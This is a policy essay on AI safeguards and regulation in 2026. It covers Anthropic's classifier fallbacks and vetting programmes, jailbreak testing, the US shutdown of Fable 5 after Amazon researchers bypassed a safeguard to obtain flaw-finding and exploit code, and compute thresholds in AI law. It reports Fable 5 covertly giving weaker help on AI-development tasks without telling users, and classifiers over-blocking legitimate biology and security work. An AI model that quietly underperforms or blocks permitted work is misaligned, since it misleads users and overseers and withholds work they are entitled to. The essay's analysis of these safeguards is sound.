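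Sending blocked requests to a weaker model keeps the loss from each block small when that model can also answer well, as it can for a student's question about cells. The loss is much greater for someone who needs the stronger model to develop a medicine, and ten minutes is the wrong measure of that loss.

### The August change

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked outside and internal experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. It announced the result on 7 August. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

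People could now ask Fable 5 to explain a blood test or help with biology homework, and doctors could use it for more of their clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic accepted that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports an 85% fall in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That matters less to a scientist than to a student. The figure excludes requests from a toxicologist working on an antidote, because Anthropic designed the classifier to block toxicology and counts those blocks as correct, even though the toxicologist loses just as much as if the blocks were mistakes.

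Anthropic eased its restrictions on security work in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the security safeguards. This was partly because Anthropic now allowed the public model to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Penetration testing and searching finished programs for flaws without their source code also still went to Opus models. This division is sensible because a defender can often repair a flaw without writing an attack, but it doesn't help a tester whose client wants proof that the flaw is dangerous.

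### What the public version still lacks

In November, Anthropic replaced both models with 5.2 versions, which again share the same weights. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public version scored 74.6% on a broad test of scientific work and the restricted-access version scored 75.3%. The safeguards lowered the score by less than one percentage point, which is good evidence that a developer can restrict a few subjects without harming most scientific work. As with the 5% of sessions, though, the average is little guide to the effect on people who work in the restricted subjects. The drop can also be larger on other tests. On one programming test, Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1.

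Protein design is one of the abilities Anthropic withholds. Many modern medicines work by binding to a target in the body, and designing a molecule that binds well is an early step in developing them. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design such molecules for 12 targets and sent them to outside laboratories. Nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. A small drug company without access to Mythos might have to make and test several times as many designs to find as many that work.

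Fallback also becomes harder as the weaker models improve. On a protein-design test, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6%, which was below Mythos 5.2 (85.1%) but above Mythos 5.1 (79.1%), a model that Anthropic restricts to vetted users. Opus 5.5 therefore has biology classifiers like Fable's and passes dual-use requests down to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. If this continues, unvetted biologists will have to keep using an old model while everybody else gets newer ones, and the gap will grow.

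### Who gets through the vetting

Trusted access is meant to give these people what the classifier takes away. Anthropic has one programme for life scientists and another for security workers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for the second:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
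| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems or payment networks | Organisations, for up to 25 people, after a review with the US government | None |

An independent researcher can get into the lowest tier fairly easily, with an identity document, perhaps a selfie, and a description of the work. The upper tiers are only for organisations, so an independent researcher can't get into them, however skilled.

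A small testing firm can apply for the middle tier, but it needs more paperwork than a well-known one. A firm with a recognised accreditation, or recent public credit for finding a flaw, can submit that as its only proof of qualifications. Other firms must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply evidence of recent work. Every applicant for this tier must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. These demands are reasonable for a tool that helps people break into computers, but a three-person firm may need weeks to meet them, whereas a large bank probably does already.

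Institutions without a security team depend on products and services from companies that can pass these reviews. Anthropic lets approved firms do security work for customers, but they must apply separately for each service.

Location has mattered as much as size. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US organisations could use it, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others. The company had recently offered 10,000 free or cheap subscriptions to scientists around the world (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). These help laboratories that lack money, but a laboratory in Nairobi studying a local virus would still have had its most important questions sent to a weaker model.

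### OpenAI's version

OpenAI also vets life scientists, but it built them a separate model instead of lifting the safeguards on its main public one. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes the model, which is for biology and drug discovery and which OpenAI launched in April for large US customers. To use it, an organisation must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper oversight, and restrict the model to approved staff in a secure system. Anthropic was already using similar conditions in May 2025, when it vetted exempt users by hand for legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security.

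OpenAI has since opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. It also offers those without an enterprise account a workspace that OpenAI manages, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. This should help smaller institutions, since they don't have to build the secure system themselves. But they still have to show that they have good governance, which is easier for a drug company with a compliance office than for a new laboratory.

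How much an unvetted scientist loses without access to the specialized model depends on how far it outperforms the general one. An updated GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% on a test about real laboratory procedures, against 55.8% for OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.5. In medicinal chemistry, GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%. These gains are useful but not enormous, and the safeguards on the general model may matter more to a scientist than the difference in ability.

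For that problem, OpenAI has a second arrangement, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its ordinary services. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Vetted users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with making weapons. Institutions must have a service agreement with OpenAI and apply through their account representative, so a university department that has never been a customer would have to become one first.

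OpenAI gives another reason for trusted access in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The company wants advanced AI to give an advantage to the people who detect and respond to biological threats, which neither a ban nor filtering can do.

### When a company decides who is trusted

In Europe, government officials decide who may buy strong hydrogen peroxide, under published regulations. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly write their own access criteria and apply them to their own customers. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a security team's access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic reviews that application too.

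The companies know their models better than any official does, and they can act within hours. They also have commercial interests, and the launch of Fable 5 showed why this matters. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model's 319-page system card disclosed an additional restriction on advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 would give weaker help with such work without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of its traffic.

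AI researchers objected within hours. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, who had proposed regulating developers, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. It kept the restriction, and a narrow set of AI development tasks still triggers a fallback on Fable 5.1.

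Making the restriction visible was an important improvement. A user who sees a notice can try another model or complain, and outsiders can count how often blocks occur, as in the test with 120 exam questions. If a model gives worse answers without a notice, a medical researcher might build a diagnostic program on bad advice and never find out why it fails, and nobody outside the company could measure the false positives.

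The question of who should make access decisions remains open even when those decisions are visible. The US government is already involved. It helped Anthropic design its life-science programme and takes part in the highest-level security reviews. A legislature could go further and set the criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal in law, as the European rules on explosives do for licences. This would probably help small institutions most, since large customers can negotiate for themselves. But it would also slow companies in removing dangerous users, unless the law let them suspend access first and explain afterwards.

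### Research that looks the same as an attack

Some false positives are hard to remove even with a much better classifier. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why it still blocks dual-use biology.

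At these steps, a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might type the same request, and the terrorist can imitate the rest of the researcher's conversation. Telling them apart then requires information about the person, such as their employer, laboratory licence or published work.

Trusted access is therefore a necessary part of the safeguard for this kind of research. Without it, restricting the subject effectively bans using the model for that research. Counting blocked sessions may greatly understate the lost benefits, because one session with a vaccine developer can be worth more than thousands about homework.

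Vetting can fail because a trusted laboratory may have a dishonest employee, or an attacker may steal an employee's account. These risks are a good reason to limit how many people in an organisation may use a model's most dangerous abilities, and to keep blocking help with weapons even for vetted users.

### Imperfect resistance to jailbreaks

All the figures for blocked attackers hold only if the classifier detects harmful requests that have been disguised. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. An outside partner tried harmful security requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first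 test.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. It again tested Fable 5.1's security safeguards itself and commissioned outside tests, and it reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. These results are encouraging for public tests and hired testers, but they are weaker evidence that the safeguards would withstand a foreign intelligence service, which would have more time and no reason to report what it found.

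Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, since a disguise that fails once will probably fail again, and a company that sees dozens of blocked requests can close the account. To spot such patterns, Anthropic decided at the launch to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days. This reduced privacy for every business customer, including those who never asked about a restricted subject. The company has since begun offering eligible customers an exemption and is developing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

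Anthropic aims to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can detect them before people use them widely. This approach is well suited to stopping most cybercrime, because a gang usually needs a method that works repeatedly, and the developer can retrain the classifier after the first few attacks. It is less suited to biology, where a few good answers may be all an attacker needs. A developer therefore has reason to keep a wider safety margin in biology than in computer security, provided it also gives vetted biologists a way around the restrictions.

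## June 2026, when the United States restricted two models outright

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government restricted the whole model because researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of its safeguards. The government also restricted Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer worldwide, and Fable 5 stayed off for about 19 days. Few governments have ever restricted a whole model, so the episode is useful evidence of what such a restriction does.

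### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that relied on cooperation, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency would use secret tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to need special care. Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help select. Trump included a clause stating that nothing in that section of the order authorised compulsory licensing. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, so the framework did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out on 9 June.

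Anthropic had shown the government the model anyway. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A similar source told Axios only that officials had not objected.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By the company's account, at 1 pm they gave it 90 minutes to do so.

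The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. It required a licence before any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
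|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | US organisations on a government list |
| From 1 July | The public | Listed US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated for others |

The partial exemption of 26 June also covered foreign staff at the listed organisations and at Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

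### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Part of the procedure was ordinary. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement starts immediately, without public consultation, and the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to control chip sales to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

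Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied this requirement worldwide, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence.

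The more basic difficulty is that a customer abroad only sends prompts and receives answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

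The government could answer that a foreign laboratory might copy the model by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs doesn't count as an export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the legal authority plausible. Export law clearly covers a model's weights, but ordinary users never receive those. Some answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. To justify banning all foreign access, the department would then have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop such answers, which the two sides disputed.

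No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond the export statute and that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic negotiated with the government over the order rather than suing. Three days before the letter, an article in Just Security had predicted that the courts would immediately frustrate any compulsory permits without plausible backing in statute, but this has not been tested.

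### Two interested accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote that the models might be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. The administration was not a neutral judge of Anthropic, because the two were already in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

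Anthropic had an equally strong interest in making the bypass look harmless, since it had lost its best product and had confidentially filed to go public. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that when it tried the same tasks on weaker models, many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

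If Anthropic is right, what Amazon demonstrated added almost no risk. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers tried. A more skilled attacker might have used the same technique to get something from Fable 5 that Haiku 4.5 couldn't produce. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders can't easily check this.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gave the closest thing to an independent assessment of Amazon's report, although Anthropic had shared the report with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report, because the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

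Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's AI testing centre, CAISI, handles such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it weakens the government's case, though officials could still have thought the remaining risk too high for a model this good at hacking.

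### What the repair cost

Anthropic got the controls lifted partly by restricting the model further. It trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how much more often, so nobody outside the company can judge how serious this drawback is. Some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Sending more requests to Opus 4.8 might explain these complaints, but so might higher expectations after a three-week wait.

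Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that other security experts feared developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on, to avoid punishment. To some extent this happened. Anthropic describes what the bypass unlocked as routine defensive work, so it made the model worse at something it considered mostly harmless to restore access to the rest of its abilities. This worked out very well for users such as lawyers and students, but it disadvantaged programmers until at least September, when Anthropic relaxed its security safeguards.

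### Who lost the use of the models

Legion's complaint is the most detailed account of a customer's loss. The company builds drafting and case-management tools on Anthropic's models, and part of its development team is Canadian and works in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That is hard to accept in full, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, Anthropic's older models still worked, and any competitor that relied on Fable 5 lost it at the same time. Still, Legion lost a tool overnight although nobody suspected its programmers of anything.

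The order also interrupted safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too, and Rozenshtein points out that such controls may exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Security workers protested within two days. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and more than 100 people in the industry eventually signed it, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, argued that defenders obey such restrictions but attackers don't, and that attackers probably have models almost as powerful. Many of these people use or sell AI security tools, so they had commercial as well as professional reasons to object.

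Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), names healthcare, scientific research, software development, critical infrastructure and national defence as fields that increasingly depend on frontier models. The list is better evidence of what a long restriction would affect than of what people lost in June, since few hospitals reorganise their work around a model in three days. The members also asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order.

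These complaints don't measure the total loss, but the invented example from earlier gives a sense of its scale. If the model's 100 units of benefit arrive evenly over a year, losing the model for 19 days removes 100 × 19/365, or about 5.2 units. The targeted safeguard in the example removed roughly the same amount. The true loss would be smaller because people could switch to an older model.

### The case for a temporary stop

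A short shutdown can therefore be worthwhile even if it prevents only a modest amount of harm. Sacks's defence of the order fits this reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes him as writing that the administration acted "reluctantly", after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused its request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

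Another official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Giving the government a head start was reasonable for a model that was unusually good at finding flaws. However, each reason for the restriction implied a different end date, and customers had no way of knowing which one applied. Anthropic could repair a classifier in days or weeks, the government might take longer to repair its computers, and the danger of diversion to foreign spies might never end.

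Some people concerned with AI safety also welcomed the result. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *American government takes down Claude Fable*, argued that Anthropic had not shown that its safeguards worked reliably enough, and hoped that companies would now have to prove their models were safe, but thought the procedure was obviously bad. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

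I think the case for a pause is strong for the first few days. On 12 June, officials had a report of a bypass in one of the most capable hacking models ever released, and they could not yet know how far somebody might widen it. A pause would have given testers time to find out. The case weakened as the days passed, especially if less capable models really could do everything in the report.

The sum of 5.2 units also leaves out the effect on trust. Nobody told customers that the shutdown would last 19 days, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) advises businesses to prepare for suddenly losing American models. An essay in Lawfare accepts that export controls on such a model could be justifiable but warns that denying technology to foreigners can speed up their search for alternatives. It reports that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests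 to many models, grew from less than 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that growth must have had other causes, but foreign companies now have one more reason to choose open-weight models, because nobody can switch them off.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI accepted limits before its next release and so avoided an order. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, at the government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices made the request and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

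OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but objected to making this kind of process permanent, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. The limits covered all three versions of the model, including the mid-priced Terra. OpenAI described Terra as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, at half the price. Withholding Terra probably prevented little harm, although OpenAI reported strong results for all three versions on a test of hacking ability.

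The United States still has no formal licensing system for AI models, but an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. This seems right for American companies with closed models of that ability, because few would refuse a request after seeing Anthropic lose its best product in an evening.

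Companies lack the protections that a proper licensing law would give them, such as published criteria, a deadline and an appeal. The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. That month the White House and leading AI companies released a separate voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as a step towards self-regulation. Londono (2026) welcomes much of it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier models unanswered.

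### How much of the damage came from haste

The June order was too broad. Officials were worried about foreign spies using one kind of ability, but the order also kept American students from using Fable 5 for essays. A government that had planned its rule in advance could have avoided much of this.

| What the government did | Result | Could a planned rule avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Made the order effective at once | Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't check nationality | Yes, if developers had time to set up checks |
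| Included every foreign person | Canadian programmers and British safety testers lost access | Yes, by exempting allies or naming countries of concern |
| Included the whole model | People lost uses that had nothing to do with hacking | Only if officials trusted a narrower safeguard |
| Set no public conditions for lifting the order | Customers couldn't plan | Yes, by publishing the conditions |

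Anthropic has already made the first of these changes easier by revising its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category of the export control list, so that all developers would know the limit. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using any threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities and checks on how widely the developer will release the model.

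The June restrictions bear on the general argument about precaution mainly because they covered whole models, and better planning might not have narrowed them. Officials who believe a classifier has failed can't rely on it to separate hacking from harmless uses such as homework, so they may see no choice but to stop all use of the model until the classifier is repaired. In this case the repair took under three weeks. If no classifier could block a danger, the restriction would last much longer, and the June episode provides little evidence about whether that would be worthwhile.

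Careful planning could also have made the order less effective. With a working nationality check, Americans would have kept access to the model, and an American criminal could have kept using the same bypass. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everybody and used export law because it was the most readily available tool.

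## Whether law can define its target without naming a technology

In June the Commerce Department restricted two models by naming them in a letter. A legislature can rarely do that, because its law has to cover models that nobody has built yet. It has to describe them instead, and many lawyers think the description should not mention any particular technology.

Technology neutrality is the principle that law should address effects or functions rather than single out a technology. A law against fraud is neutral because it applies equally to a forged letter, a phone call and an email that a chatbot wrote. A law on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations singles out a technology, so it is not neutral.

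### From telephone networks to AI

Technological neutrality entered EU law through telecommunications. A 2002 directive defined a communications network by its function, essentially as a system that conveys signals by electromagnetic means, whatever information they carry. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche report that this definition has since covered many new technologies. They wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, with support from members including Amazon and Microsoft, and say the views are their own.

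The directive's definition of a communications service worked less well because it assumed a particular way of organising the business, even though it named no technology. It covered services that consisted wholly or mainly in conveying signals, which described a traditional telephone company. Many internet calling services let people have the same conversation but fell outside the definition because they ran over somebody else's network. Some duties therefore applied only to the phone companies, which caused constant complaints until a 2018 code removed the distinction.

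People use "technology neutrality" in several senses. It can mean that products doing the same job face the same rules. It can mean regulating effects, as when a government limits carbon emissions and lets factories decide how to cut them. It can also mean wording a law so that legislators don't have to rewrite it whenever engineers change their methods. These aims can conflict. A special rule for general-purpose models treats them differently from other products that do the same job, but a law without one may go out of date sooner.

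Technology-neutral wording makes a law harder to dodge, because a company can't escape a rule about results by switching techniques. It also lets customers choose between designs. But the wording is vague, so somebody has to decide what a phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" requires of a particular product. In practice that is often an agency, a court or an unelected industry standards body. Meyers and colleagues add that smaller firms may find general rules harder to apply than precise ones.

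Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes much further and argues that new technologies rarely need new statutes. Fraud is still fraud, he writes, and the general law on injuries, contracts and crime is already in place. He expects laws written for one technology to favour the large companies that help shape them, and to become outdated because agencies are slow to revise their rules. The argument is good for defamation or faulty products, where a court can award damages, but much weaker for a pandemic, because the general law mostly applies after the harm is done.

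### Crops that avoid the rules on genetic modification

European law on genetically modified crops is a standard example of how a rule that depends on a technique can go wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, the legislation targets crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, which lets scientists insert chosen genetic material. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis instead. They expose seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random genetic changes, and keep the plants with useful traits.

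Suppose one company inserts a gene that makes wheat tolerate a weedkiller. Another irradiates 100,000 seeds, sprays the seedlings and breeds from the few that survive. Both sell wheat with the same trait, but only the first faces the special rules, even though the second company's wheat may carry other mutations that nobody looked for. Wang and colleagues write that crops made by mutagenesis, the second company's method, may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such products "perverse innovations" because they comply with the text of a rule while defeating its purpose.

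The example is slightly too simple. Breeders were irradiating seeds decades before the EU had a law on genetic modification, so the law can't fully explain the method's popularity. Lawmakers could also cite the method's long record of use as evidence about its safety, but a neutral law could have required such evidence for any new crop, whatever technique produced it.

### How the AI Act acquired a chapter on models

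In its 2021 draft of the AI Act, the European Commission sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It assumed that each system had a specific purpose and that the company selling it was responsible for the model inside. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, fit neither assumption because it had no single purpose and other companies could build products on the same model.

Companies that built products on a model they had bought said they could not take responsibility for its faults. Model developers replied that they could not take responsibility for dangers that appeared only in other companies' products. Meyers and colleagues think lawmakers could have left responsibility with whoever sold the finished system. Lawmakers instead added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy had objected to a two-tier version of these rules, arguing that the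 AI Act was supposed to regulate the application of AI and not the technology as such.

The chapter defines a general-purpose model mostly by what it can do, but it also uses a compute threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk, which brings the heaviest duties. The developer must notify the Commission and can try to rebut the presumption, but under the Act this should succeed only "exceptionally". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new statute.

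Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 17 trillion tokens instead would raise the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The extra text would probably make the model slightly better but hardly more dangerous.

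There is a strong case that the new chapter made the Act more durable, even though it was less neutral. A law organised by intended use has no obvious place for a model whose uses nobody can list, so the original draft would have been badly out of date before it took effect. On this view, naming a technology can lengthen or shorten a law's life, depending on whether it widens or narrows what the law covers.

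Meyers and colleagues are more worried, because they expect training compute to become a poor proxy for risk. Developers increasingly improve models by other means, such as distilling a large model into a small one, choosing better data, or combining several small models. Companies and officials may also argue about the number of operations instead of the danger. But this is mainly an objection to the threshold, and the chapter could work without one. Meyers and colleagues expect the threshold to matter less as the EU's AI Office gains experience, since only a manageable number of companies build such models.

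They suggest that the number of users would be a better simple test. It is easier to measure and harder to manipulate, and it reflects how many people a fault could affect. It would work for dangers such as bad medical advice, which does more harm the more people receive it. But it would be useless for the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July, which had no customers, or for a weapon that one user could build with one copy of a model.

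A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, but it can't count a model's users until after release. Outsiders can check the compute figure, and among models built in similar ways, more compute has usually meant more ability. A legislature that wants duties to start before release has few other numbers to choose from.

### Who is covered in California, New York and Illinois

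California, New York and Illinois now use almost the same tests. On 27 March 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that made the state's RAISE Act closely resemble California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which uses the same figures for compute and revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

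| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | None | The model must be general-purpose; the Commission can add models below the line |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Must be a foundation model |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | The same | Must be a foundation model with a link to New York; academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt |
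| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | The same | Must be a foundation model |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Under the act, a model is linked to New York if anyone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in the state.

The revenue test determines how heavy the duties are. Under the New York text, a start-up with revenue of $20 million and a model above the compute line would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue, counting its affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit for these large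 developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the other two states do not require one.

An earlier bill text from the New York State Senate also covered any model that a company made by distilling a frontier model, but New York dropped this from the amended definitions to match California. A firm that trains a new, small model on a large one's answers would therefore probably not be covered. The amended definitions do count later fine-tuning, so a firm that adapts a very large open-weight model might still be covered.

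The state laws may also come to cover too many models, because as computing gets cheaper, ordinary models are likely to exceed a threshold meant for frontier ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this perhaps the most common criticism of SB 1047's threshold, and an amendment to that bill added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. The earlier New York text also had a cost test, but the amended definitions do not include one. Covering ordinary models would be a serious fault in a law that required approval for every release, but it matters less when the duties are mostly to publish and report, particularly since the revenue test spares small companies the heavier duties.

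### A small model that beat larger ones

OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the same month that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. It was far smaller than the main o1 model, and they think it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

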